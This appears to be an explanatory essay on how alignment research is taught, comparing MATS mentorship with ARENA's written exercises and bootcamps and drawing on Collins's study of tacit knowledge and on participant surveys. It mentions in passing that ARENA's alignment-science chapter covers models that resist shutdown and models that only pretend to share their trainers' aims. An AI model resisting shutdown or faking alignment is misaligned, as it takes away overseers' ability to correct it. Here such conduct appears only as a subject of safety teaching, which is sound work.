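# Mentorship programs and written curricula as ways of teaching alignment research

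## Research craft and the ways it is taught

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when a system does not. Some of it is mathematics or philosophy, but much of what newcomers train for is experimental. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, has a hands-on track whose topics include interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), evaluations (testing what a model can or will do), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) and AI control (keeping a possibly untrustworthy model from doing harm). People learn this work mainly by doing written exercises, alone or in a class, or by joining a program and doing original research under someone experienced.

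Researchers spend much of their week writing code to query a model, debugging that code, reading outputs by hand, plotting numbers, and deciding whether an odd result is worth pursuing, and little of the week looks like discovery.

### An experiment with a puzzling result

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which language models do worse when they write out more reasoning before answering. Most earlier results suggested the opposite, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed highly accurate however long they reasoned, so the team wrote its own questions. A prompt would begin "You have an apple and an orange", add irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits you have. The answer was always two. As the reasoning grew longer, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to around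 85–90%. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 70% to 30%.

Those numbers alone don't establish whether long reasoning causes the mistakes. Harder questions might lead to both more reasoning and more errors. To control for difficulty, the team ranked five answers to each question by length and compared them only with each other. A model that has already made a mistake might also write more. Another version of the experiment helps address this by setting the amount of reasoning in the prompt. Claude Opus 4 still got worse with more reasoning, but DeepSeek R1 did not, so its longer reasoning may be a result of its confusion rather than the cause.

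The team then read the models' reasoning, which typically started on the irrelevant puzzles, came close to the simple answer, and went back to the puzzles. Gema and colleagues also suspected that the models misjudged a question's difficulty from its framing, so in their next experiment they made the distractors resemble famous paradoxes. When the prompt set the amount of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 did *better* with more of these distractors. The team took this as support for their suspicion, reasoning that extra distractors make a familiar paradox harder to recognise.

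A competent programmer could copy all of this from the paper, but it takes a different skill to know when to give up on the standard tests, or to see that the framing was the next thing to investigate.

### Craft and tacit knowledge

Research craft is the practical skill of choosing questions, running and debugging experiments, reading results, and deciding what to do next. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins quotes Jerome Ravetz's remark that "scientific inquiry is a craft activity", one that depends on informal and partly tacit knowledge.

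Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a skilled person uses but has not written down, or cannot. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it more narrowly, as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in words, diagrams or formulae. The clause about contact makes it true by definition that a mentor can supply what a text lacks. An essay on the blog Nintil objects that people learn plenty of skills without a teacher even when nobody can spell those skills out, and mentions the many famous guitarists who taught themselves. The broader definition is more useful for comparing mentorship with written curricula, since it leaves open whether a person can acquire such knowledge alone.

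A skill may be missing from a text for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Some research craft has never been written down, and Collins describes several reasons why. Scientists keep tricks to themselves, or a journal has no room for them. An expert and a learner attend to different details of an experiment, so the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not know to ask. Or the expert does something without realising that it is important, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Most of this could eventually be written down, and much of it is, as people come to understand a procedure better.

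Other skills are easy to describe, but people learn them only by practice. In Nintil's example, somebody who has read about cycling for a year will still wobble on a first ride. Debugging is probably like this. The standard advice (change one thing at a time, try a case where you already know the answer) fits in a paragraph, but a reader who agrees with all of it will still be slow until they have practiced for hours. A teacher may help, but well-made exercises might be enough.

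There are also skills that people cannot fully put into words. In Collins's example from algebra, a teacher can state the rule "change side, change sign", but the rules for when one *x* means the same as another are endless. Trying to list them produces a list of every past use of *x*, which is no guide to the next one. Philosophers disagree about whether science will one day spell out all such knowledge, but this hardly matters to a student if nobody can spell it out now. A mentor may not be the only way to learn these skills. Nintil proposes a large library of worked examples, each with its context, though the essay presents this as a hypothesis supported by indirect evidence.

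### The TEA laser

Collins's 1974 paper is about a case in which anyone could tell success from failure, because the laser either worked or did not. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much past half an atmosphere. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, as it soon became known, was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

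Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. They visited, telephoned or exchanged staff, and four of the twelve links he traced involved someone moving for a long stay. Twice, people tried to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built the device, and both times they failed.

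Contact did not guarantee success either. Laboratories often failed after a visit and had to go back, partly because the people with working lasers did not fully understand why they worked. Personal contact can also spread false beliefs about what matters, as well as true ones. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A group that tried to meet this standard found it too difficult. Yet another British laboratory had working lasers with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had working lasers with electrodes made from lengths of aluminium banister rail.

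Collins described one of the missing details much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance would be too high for the laser to work. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, while someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold it close to the electrode. Nobody had written this detail down, but once somebody has noticed it, it can be passed on in one sentence.

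It is harder to say how much of this applies to other fields. Collins granted that a laboratory might succeed from print alone, that rivalry and secrecy also held information back, and that this new, experimental area was probably unusually well suited to his argument. The early articles were also a poor test of learning from print, because scientists wrote them mainly to claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that one always publishes enough to show that one has done the thing and never enough for others to do it. In the 2021 interview Collins remembered the information in the journals as very good, but his 1974 account, written much closer to his interviews with the scientists, seems the safer guide. A later article did include scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors, and Collins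 did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

The case is good evidence that reports written by experts for other experts can lack what a newcomer needs, but much weaker evidence about texts written to teach. Alignment research also has an advantage over laser physics because much of its apparatus is code. Someone with the original files has an exact copy of details like the length of the capacitor lead. But they can't learn from the files why the team ran that experiment rather than another.

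### Three arrangements

Fields that rely on tacit knowledge tend to train people by apprenticeship. Matuschak observes this of research and design in *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship*. Custom might explain the pattern just as well as necessity. Alignment research is taught through both mentorship programs and written curricula.

A written curriculum consists of public text, code exercises and solutions that a newcomer can follow without a teacher. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London organisation that teaches the machine learning skills needed for alignment work. It had far more applicants than places, so it put its exercises online for people to study at their own pace, alone or in groups they form themselves.

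The same curriculum can also be taught as a bootcamp, a short course in which a group works through the exercises with help from teaching assistants. ARENA runs these as well. Its most recent one ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026, and 26 people finished it.

In a mentored program, a newcomer does original research under an experienced researcher for weeks or months. MATS is the main example outside the AI companies. It has trained more than 527 people since late 2021, and its autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, according to MATS's announcement. AI companies run similar fellowships, with their own researchers as mentors. Anthropic's offers four months of full-time research, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

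ARENA is both a public curriculum and a bootcamp, and the figures in its report on the 2026 course describe only the bootcamp's participants. The organisers chose them from 571 applicants using a coding test and interviews, and they then worked in the same building for up to five weeks. Their results do not show how well people learn from the same exercises on their own at home. One participant wrote that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than learning it faster. If many people are like that participant, the main weakness of self-study is that learners stop, and a survey of people who finished a bootcamp cannot detect this.

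Self-study and ARENA's bootcamp use the same exercises, but the bootcamp adds teachers, peers, a timetable and an admissions process. A mentored program also changes the task, from exercises with checked answers to a research project whose answer nobody knows. The distinction is not absolute, since the bootcamp ends with a week on a small project of the participant's own. If a MATS fellow does better than someone who studied alone, the cause could be the mentor, the open problem, the paid time, or the qualities that got the fellow admitted.

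### Four steps to independence

Independent competence is the ability to choose, carry out and write up a sound research project without supervision. People develop it gradually, and dividing their progress into four steps is useful.

A learner first reproduces a known result. One exercise set in *New ARENA material*, from early 2026, is a guided replication of *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that true and false statements form a clean linear pattern in a language model's internal activity. Since the pattern is known to exist, a learner who fails to find it probably has a bug in their code.

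The next stage is an assigned project. Someone else picks the question, but this time the answer is unknown. If an expected effect doesn't appear, the newcomer has to find out whether the cause is a bug or a fact about the model.

The researcher then chooses the project, which requires research taste, the judgement behind open choices such as which idea to pursue and when to drop it. A person who can do this and carry the project through to a sound write-up already meets the definition.

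The last step is to supervise others. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in the summer of 2023, became a research scientist at Anthropic, and has since mentored newcomers at MATS and at SPAR, another mentorship program. One reason to put this step last is that the failed intermediaries in Collins's study had all the details but could not teach work they had not done themselves.

These steps are easier to define than to observe. The study of counting questions has six authors from the Anthropic Fellows Program and three from Anthropic, and nobody can tell from the list of names who thought of the question. A fellow who did a large share of that work has surely carried out a project, but their ability to choose one cannot be judged from a publication record.

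## How ARENA's written exercises teach

ARENA's exercises grew out of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Lightcone Infrastructure first ran in Berkeley in January 2022. Their announcement, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, described three weeks on PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and on building and training transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the course with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. Before the second run that August, Shlegeris explained in Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* that participants would write many small programs in a planned order instead of reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones, because they would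 learn faster if they found out sooner whether their work was right.

MLAB stopped after two runs, and Redwood Research shares the MLAB curriculum only on request. ARENA, whose exercises are public, continued much of MLAB's approach. By its second course, in the summer of 2023, it was combining MLAB's exercises with a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton and open-source tutorials by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Participants gave that course's chapter on training very large models poor ratings, and O'Rourke and McDougall decided to move the chapter's most important parts into other chapters. ARENA added a week on evaluations in 2024.

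The 2026 version has five chapters. The first, Fundamentals, covers PyTorch and how networks learn. The second covers interpretability, starting with transformers and then methods for studying how they work internally. The third covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and the fourth covers evaluations. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote the newest chapter, on alignment science. It has five sets of exercises, each taking a day or two, on topics such as models that resist being shut down and models that only pretend to share their trainers' aims. The bootcamp gives every chapter except this one its own week.

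### Rebuilding GPT-2

In one exercise, learners spend about a day rebuilding GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *GPT-2 From Scratch*, a learner's record of following Nanda's tutorial, lists the model's parts in the order people usually write them. For each part, learners read an explanation, fill in an empty function, run a test, and can then look at a worked solution.

Layer normalisation is the easiest part. The small version of GPT-2 keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training is more stable if these lists stay at a similar scale. The layer therefore gives each list *x* a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies weights and biases that the model has learned:

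output = weight × (*x* − mean) / √(variance + ε) + bias

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learner writes this formula in a few lines of code. The test runs the same numbers through the learner's layer and the matching layer of a working GPT-2, then compares the results. If the learner forgets the square root, the code still runs without errors and returns a table of the right size, but the comparison exposes the mistake.

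Attention, which lets a token draw information from the tokens before it, takes longer. GPT-2 runs many attention heads in parallel. In each head, the learner multiplies every token's list of numbers by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score of token *i* for token *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64, the number of entries in a query). The model has to predict the next token without seeing it, so the learner replaces the scores for later tokens with a huge negative number. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, with almost no weight on later tokens. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a last matrix turns the average into the head's output.

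Suppose a learner leaves out the step that hides later tokens. During training, the model's error would fall very fast because the model could use the tokens it was supposed to predict. A beginner could easily mistake this for success, but a test against a reference implementation would fail within seconds.

*Building GPT-2 from scratch*, another walk-through, finishes by loading the real GPT-2's weights into the hand-built copy and checking that the two predict the same next tokens. This check is demanding because a mistake in almost any part of the copy would change its predictions. MLAB's participants did the same with BERT, an older language model from Google. The worked solution then shows the same functions with a comment on nearly every step, so a learner who has passed can still compare their approach with a more experienced programmer's.

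### Finding an induction head

Learners then look inside a working model for induction heads, among other things. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the current token is "Harry", an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Harry" and predicts that it will come next. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp* explains that this depends on a head in an earlier layer, which stores at each position information about the previous token. The position of "Potter" therefore contains the information that "Harry" came before it, and the induction head uses this information to attend to "Potter".

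The usual way to find an induction head is to give the model a string of random tokens twice in a row. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict them only in the second copy, by copying from the first. With 50 random tokens, the token at position 60 also appeared at position 10, so an induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11, which is 49 places back. The learner writes a function that averages each head's attention to the position 49 places back over the whole second copy, and finds that a few heads score far above the rest.

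*Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes working through a version of this exercise from Hilton's curriculum in around eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material. ARENA's helper functions handled some of the work. This is typical of the format, in which the parts that would teach the learner little are already written.

### How a result becomes an exercise

According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, a guide by one of the course's main writers, an exercise starts with a published result, preferably one with code. The writer reproduces it, often over one intense weekend, while noting anything confusing. Those notes become the explanations. The writer then cuts the code into pieces that each test a single idea, and anything that caused trouble the first time is likely to become a hint. One method for tracing how parts of a model affect each other had many variants, some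 of them complicated, so the simplest variant became the opening exercise.

The learner follows the same steps as the exercise's writer, but without most of the dead ends. They don't have to search for a problem that is both worth solving and solvable, and because the answer is known, their work can be tested automatically. Dividing the work into small pieces helps at least as much. When a test fails on a ten-line function, the learner has only ten lines to check, whereas if they reproduce a whole paper and the final graph looks wrong, the mistake could be anywhere in hundreds of lines of code.

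ARENA's written exercises are good training for skills like debugging, which improve mainly with practice. A learner can write a dozen functions in a day and find out within minutes whether each one works.

### What the exercises leave out

The same design means that learners don't choose the question. The guide's author looks for results in active areas that don't need much computing power, and wants most sections to end with a satisfying plot or some output from a model. The author decided against exercises on causal tracing, a way of locating where a model stores facts, partly because it requires carefully following an exact procedure and teaches few new ideas. That seems right for a course, but plenty of research consists of careful execution with no satisfying plot at the end, so the exercises give learners an unusually satisfying sample of research.

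Learners also miss some of the gaps in the original papers. While preparing one set of exercises, the author worked with some of the people behind the paper and could ask them what parts of it meant. Collins's laser builders relied on similar conversations. Here the author put the answers into the exercises, which helps learners understand the paper but gives them no practice in noticing that a paper has left something out.

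Exercises also remove something more important, the uncertainty about whether an effect exists. Learners can safely blame a bug when an exercise doesn't produce the expected result, but that habit could do harm in original research. Someone who keeps changing the code until the effect appears may publish an effect that doesn't exist. No one seems to have surveyed ARENA's learners about whether this happens, so it remains only a concern.

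Learners also don't have to decide when they have enough evidence, because they stop when the exercises end. Gema and colleagues had to decide whether their first results were enough. The induction-head material does teach that some kinds of evidence are stronger than others. An attention pattern is only a clue, measuring how much a head contributes to the prediction is stronger evidence, and working out the mechanism from the weights is stronger still.

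McDougall has tried to restore some of this. In one exercise in *New ARENA material*, learners examine a failed attempt at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and work out why it failed. In another set, they take cases in which a model seemed to misbehave and test whether there is a more innocent explanation, such as the model being confused. These exercises probably come closest to research judgement. But learners know from the start that the steering failed and that somebody has found an explanation, while a researcher with a disappointing graph knows neither.

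The projects at the end of the bootcamp go further, since participants pick a question that has no prepared answer. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall saw them as a test of whether people could use the material unsupervised. Twelve of the 15 participants who answered agreed that their project had given them a clearer idea of independent research and left them better prepared for it. However, three of the four projects that O'Rourke and McDougall singled out as impressive had named mentors.

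### What learners say they gained

ARENA asks its bootcamp participants to rate their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), before the course and on its last day. The table gives the averages for the three latest courses. PPO and DQN are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and a circuit is a group of model components that together carry out some task.

| Self-rating, before → after | ARENA 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025, 27 people) | ARENA 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026, 29 people) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026, 26 people) |
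|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Identifying a circuit | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Building a DQN agent | 4.2 → 7.6 | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | no figure | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.2 → 8.7 | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |

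A few averages differ slightly within ARENA's reports. The final interpretability score for ARENA 8.0 is 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another, and two of the starting scores for ARENA 6.0 vary by 0.3.

Every rating rose by at least 2.4 points across three groups with rather different backgrounds. People also finished more confident about the specific things they had built than about the subject as a whole. In ARENA's latest course, ratings for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 6.0, while ratings for building a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. This difference could arise because the exercises mainly teach people to do what is in them, or because honest participants had learned how large the subject is.

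These are self-ratings from the taught course, not test scores or results for people studying alone, and there was no comparison group. People who have just spent a month on a course they enjoyed may overrate their progress. But some participants in the autumn 2025 course said they had rated themselves too high at the start, before they knew how much there was to learn, which would make the gains look too small. ARENA has since asked participants to reassess their first ratings. In the January 2026 course, roughly equal numbers said they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the latest course, most thought their first ratings were broadly accurate, a sizeable minority thought they were too low, and two thought they were too high.

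Differences between the courses are even harder to interpret. The January group arrived with more experience with reinforcement learning, and the latest group included many doctoral students from outside AI safety. The final interpretability rating fell from 7.0 to 6.4 after ARENA added material to that week, and some participants reported finishing only about half of the planned material. The additions may have been too much, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the drop could easily reflect who happened to attend.

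As of 2026, ARENA's reports still rely mostly on surveys, though a better measure wouldn't be hard to design. Participants could attempt an unfamiliar exercise at the start of the course and a similar one at the end, and the automatic tests could mark both. For the final projects, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed in 2023 to score depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality.

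### The evaluations week

In the evaluations week, learners write tests for a language model, either as multiple-choice questions or as tasks for an agent that can act on a computer. They choose a danger to test for, use a model to generate questions, and run the questions with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Participants in the latest course often found these exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks, and said they got less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted ARENA to explain more clearly what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Only one of the 26 chose this week as their favourite, against nine for interpretability and eight for reinforcement learning. Several of the critics still wanted to keep the week.

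Lack of polish is one explanation, and there is a precedent for it. In 2023 participants rated how well structured the material was, giving the interpretability chapter a median of 9 out of 10, reinforcement learning 6 and large-scale training 5. O'Rourke and McDougall attributed much of the difference to less testing of the weaker chapters with learners. Reinforcement learning has since become one of the most popular weeks, so revision can evidently help a lot.

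A learner can check a PPO agent by seeing whether it learns to balance a pole, but evaluations have no equivalent check. Suppose a learner has written 100 questions meant to show whether a model seeks power. An automatic test can confirm that each question has four options and that the file loads, but not that the questions measure power-seeking. The model may be choosing whichever answer sounds most helpful, or favouring option A. There is also no reference evaluation to compare with, as there is a reference GPT-2.

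ARENA could add some of what participants asked for directly to the text. A page on baselines could cover shuffling the answer options and trying the questions on a model that should score low. A page on significance could show that a score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance. Polishing the text further will help learners less in judging whether their questions capture the danger they had in mind. The latest course was the fifth to include an evaluations week, and ARENA had already rebuilt the part on agents for the autumn 2025 course.

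The evaluations week had the weakest feedback, yet in all three courses participants' confidence rose more in evaluations than in the other two main topics, and finished higher. Evaluations may be easier, and participants thought they could have learned a good deal of it alone. People may also feel surer of themselves when they have no test to show them they are wrong. A survey of self-ratings can't separate these two explanations.

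## What teachers and fellow students add to the same exercises

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant, describes the usual day at ARENA's bootcamp. It starts with a lecture at ten and ends at six, with breaks for lunch and in the afternoon. After the lecture, participants work through the exercises in pairs, and teaching assistants help when a pair gets stuck. Participants eat lunch and dinner at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, where many of the people they eat with work on AI safety.

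### Getting unstuck

A learner whose code fails a test can look at a hint or the worked solution, but the solution only shows correct code, not what the learner misunderstood. Suppose someone writing an attention head applies the softmax along the wrong axis, so that each token's weights don't add up to 1. They can copy the right axis from the solution, pass the test, and still be confused about what the axes stand for. A teaching assistant who asks them what each axis means will probably find the confusion in a minute or two.

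Participants at ARENA's latest bootcamp could request an assistant through Slack, and several named the teaching, including this arrangement, among the best things about the course. ML Safety Scholars, an online program that the Center for AI Safety ran in the summer of 2022, also added teaching assistants, along with deadlines and a stipend, to courses that anyone could study online. Thomas Woodside hired the assistants because, as he explained in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, people studying alone can search online when they get stuck, but this can be slow and demotivating. Students could also post written questions, which Woodside thought useful but no substitute for talking to an assistant.

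A participant who calls an assistant at the first error may get less practice at debugging. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* advises solo learners to identify which piece of information they are missing, take only that piece from the solution, and solve the rest themselves. Assistants could follow the same rule. No one seems to have tested whether people who had assistants end up better or worse at debugging on their own.

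### Working in pairs

A 2025 graduate of the bootcamp wrote that guide. Participants programmed in pairs for six to seven hours a day, which the graduate thinks many people couldn't keep up alone. Partners take turns, so neither has to concentrate fully the whole time, and when one gets stuck, the other often knows how to go on. The graduate never tried studying alone, so the comparison with solo study is an informed guess.

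Many participants in ARENA's latest course credited pair programming with teaching them informal skills that weren't in the curriculum. These might include how to read a long error message or which variable to print first when something breaks. The laser builders Collins studied picked up habits in a similar way when they visited each other's laboratories.

Uneven pairs are harder to judge. In *Deco's Quick takes*, Deco, a software engineer who attended ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, describes often being the weaker partner and learning a lot from it, because the stronger one could demonstrate whatever was unclear. The account doesn't show what the stronger partners gained. In another course, which changed the pairs every week, some participants felt that differences in skill held them back. ARENA asks participants every day how their pairing went and uses an algorithm to match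 people who work well together. Even so, pair programming divided opinion in the latest course more than anything else did.

Pairs also have to work on the same material at the same pace, while someone working alone can skip what they don't need. The 2025 guide recommends skipping quite a lot, including an early ray tracing exercise that teaches more about handling arrays of numbers than most learners will use.

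### Lectures, the timetable and lunch

Lectures seem the easiest part to replace, since a recording or a good written explanation could serve much of the same purpose. Around ten of the 26 participants in ARENA's latest course criticised the lectures, mostly for being rushed, while about as many praised them. One suggestion was for participants to read the material first and meet later so the lecturer could answer their questions, which a text can't do.

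It is much harder for a written curriculum to hold people to a timetable. ARENA could publish one, but nobody would notice if a reader at home ignored it. At the bootcamp, participants have a partner waiting for them at ten o'clock. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* is quite critical of the course's content, but still says that people work much harder there than they otherwise would.

Participants in the latest course repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field at lunch and dinner. One said that eating with different people made it easier to ask for help, and another valued finding out what others considered important, especially for continuing to learn alone. Finding this out may be an early step towards research taste. Exercises can teach a method without revealing that much of the field has lost interest in it, which people tend to mention over lunch. People can also pass on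 fashions and mistakes, as Collins's laser builders did.

Some people think being around other people matters more than the teaching. In the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, one former participant said the most valuable things they gained were the confidence to pursue research, the validation of getting in, friendships, and exposure to people at LISA. They thought working through the exercises hadn't made them much better at research. An ARBOx staff member replied that participants rated the course 9.15 out of 10 for developing technical skills, but agreed that much of its value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from self-study. The validation comes from being admitted, so better exercises on ARENA's website couldn't provide it.

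### How much faster people learn

ARENA asks participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level by studying alone. In the latest course they guessed, on average, 2.6 weeks for fundamentals, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. The bootcamp teaches each in one week, so four taught weeks replaced an estimated 9.6 weeks of self-study, a ratio of 2.4. The fifth week of the program is for final projects, which the estimates don't cover, but ARENA's report includes it in the comparison, which would lower the ratio to 1.9.

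These numbers are weak evidence because the participants were imagining a course of study they hadn't tried. They had also just spent a month with teachers they liked, which might lead them to overrate the help. But people are often too optimistic about how fast they will work, so the guesses could be too low. It's also unclear how much work a week includes, if few people can do six or seven hours of this a day on their own.

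The question also makes sense only for participants who would eventually have reached the same level on their own. Someone who would have given up in the third week can't give a sensible number. In ARENA's 2023 course, most participants said they couldn't have learned the transformer material without the program. One person in the latest course thought they would have learned less than a tenth of the curriculum alone.

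Participants in ARENA's January 2026 course gave estimates that add up to 9.4 weeks. This total agrees with the other course's, but the individual estimates were less consistent. The estimate for fundamentals rose from 1.6 weeks to 2.6 between the two courses, while the one for interpretability fell by nearly as much. The January group included more software engineers and arrived more confident with PyTorch, so the change in fundamentals may only reflect the different mix of participants.

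It is also odd that evaluations have the lowest estimate, since that week had so little automatic feedback that one might expect a teacher to save participants the most time there. Perhaps the assistants couldn't, in a week, teach people to judge an evaluation, or participants were thinking mainly of the parts that are easy to learn alone, such as using the software.

A few people have recorded how long self-study took them. Deco spent about four weeks on the fundamentals after ARBOx, having decided to slow down, make flashcards and read around the subject. Another learner spent 8.7 hours on the fundamentals and 42.7 hours on ARENA altogether, skipping some of it, according to ziyuewang25's *ARENA learning experience*. The 42.7 hours equal about six or seven days at the bootcamp's pace. Two people are too few to estimate an average, but the gap between them suggests that the time self-study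 takes depends heavily on how much a learner decides to cover, and how thoroughly.

### How many people finish

The participant who valued ARENA for its structure and motivation was describing a different benefit from speed. The bootcamp saves six weeks for a person who would have finished alone in ten, but a person who would have stopped after the fundamentals learns most of what they know about interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations there.

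James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA's program, wrote in the same online discussion that people generally struggle to work through the materials themselves. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many succeed. When ARENA launched its new website in early 2026, user accounts and progress trackers were still planned, and without them it is hard to count who starts and who finishes. Study groups without teachers don't seem to have published figures either. One plan for such groups, *ARENA in 12 weeks*, puts people in fixed groups of two or three that meet for three to four hours a week. That comes to 36 to 48 hours together, roughly a third of the time bootcamp participants spend programming in the four taught weeks. *ARENA in 12 weeks* tells groups not to worry about finishing every exercise.

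The closest evidence comes from TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, a 14-week course for people who can't leave their jobs or studies. It first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday from 9:30 to 5 to hear a lecture and work through ARENA's exercises in pairs, with help from one remote teaching assistant. They also studied for about three and a half hours a week outside these sessions. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. Of the 21 who started, 19 finished.

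Those 19 put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. TARA's 90% completion rate can't be compared directly with that average, because it covers a shorter curriculum. TARA left out reinforcement learning, since the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at one ARENA day per Saturday. The 41.8% is also a guess by people who had just shown they could finish a course, and it excludes the two who dropped out.

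Records from free online courses suggest that such guesses may be too high. In *MOOC Completion and Retention in the Context of Student Intent*, Reich (2014) studied nine courses from HarvardX, Harvard's online teaching initiative. An average of 6% of registrants earned a certificate. Many had only wanted to look around, so Reich also asked people about their intentions at the start. Among those who planned to earn a certificate, 22% did.

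The completion rate depends just as much on whom you count in *From Early Participation to Later Completion* (2026), a study of 876 people in a program of self-paced courses. Of the 416 who enrolled in the program's introductory AI course, 225 finished, which is 54% of those who enrolled but 26% of everyone in the program.

| Course | Who is counted | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|
| HarvardX, 2013–14 (Reich) | Everyone who registered | 6% |
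| HarvardX, 2013–14 (Reich) | Those who planned to earn a certificate | 22% |
| Self-paced AI course (*From Early Participation to Later Completion*) | Those who enrolled | 54% |
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 (Woodside) | 104 students | 61% |
| First TARA course, 2025 (TARA) | 21 participants | 90% |
| Latest bootcamp, 2026 (ARENA) | 27 participants | 96% |

Courses with more support have higher completion rates, but they also choose their students more carefully and ask more of them at the start. Most of ARENA's participants would probably have finished much of the material without that support. TARA is more informative because it was less selective, accepting 21 of its 46 applicants without interviews. Still, with so few participants, its 90% completion rate is compatible with a true rate of around 70%, and the bond may partly explain that result.

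*Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reported that TARA had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first course of 2026, which should give a firmer completion rate. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, posted when applications opened for the next course, lists results on satisfaction and careers but no completion rate for 2026. Nine of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA tracked had found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year.

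ML Safety Scholars had teachers, deadlines and money, but 41 students still dropped out, which suggests that these may not be enough. Thirteen gave personal, family or health reasons, and 12 wanted to spend their time on other things. Many hadn't believed that the program would take 30 to 40 hours a week. It was also entirely online, and some students found that the others in their discussion groups had switched off their cameras and weren't talking. TARA's teacher was remote too, but its students sat in the same room, which may be the more important difference.

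Better exercises alone probably won't keep people from dropping out. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, looked at 565 runs of online courses from Harvard and MIT and found that completion rates hadn't improved in six years, despite the work put into course design. In 52% of registrations, the person never opened the course. The paper also cites research finding that the support that helps students most comes mainly from advisers, tutors and groups of peers. That research is about students taking degrees, who have more to lose by dropping out than someone trying ARENA in the evenings.

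People who can't get a place on a course can find out early whether self-study suits them. In the 2026 study of self-paced courses, 209 of the 438 people who took part in some activity in the first week finished a course, compared with 21 of the 438 who didn't. Taking part early may not cause people to finish, but it is a useful sign that they will. The 2025 guide to studying ARENA alone suggests a similar test, in which people do the prerequisites, then the day on image-recognition networks, then the day on building a transformer, and see how long each takes.

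## How a mentored research project works at MATS

MATS gives each fellow a mentor, a research manager, money for experiments and about three months to do a piece of original research. The summer 2026 program lasted 12 weeks and was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The autumn program lasted 10 weeks and ended on December 4, and the next one will run for 12 weeks from January 19, 2027. Most fellows work in Berkeley and most of the others in London.

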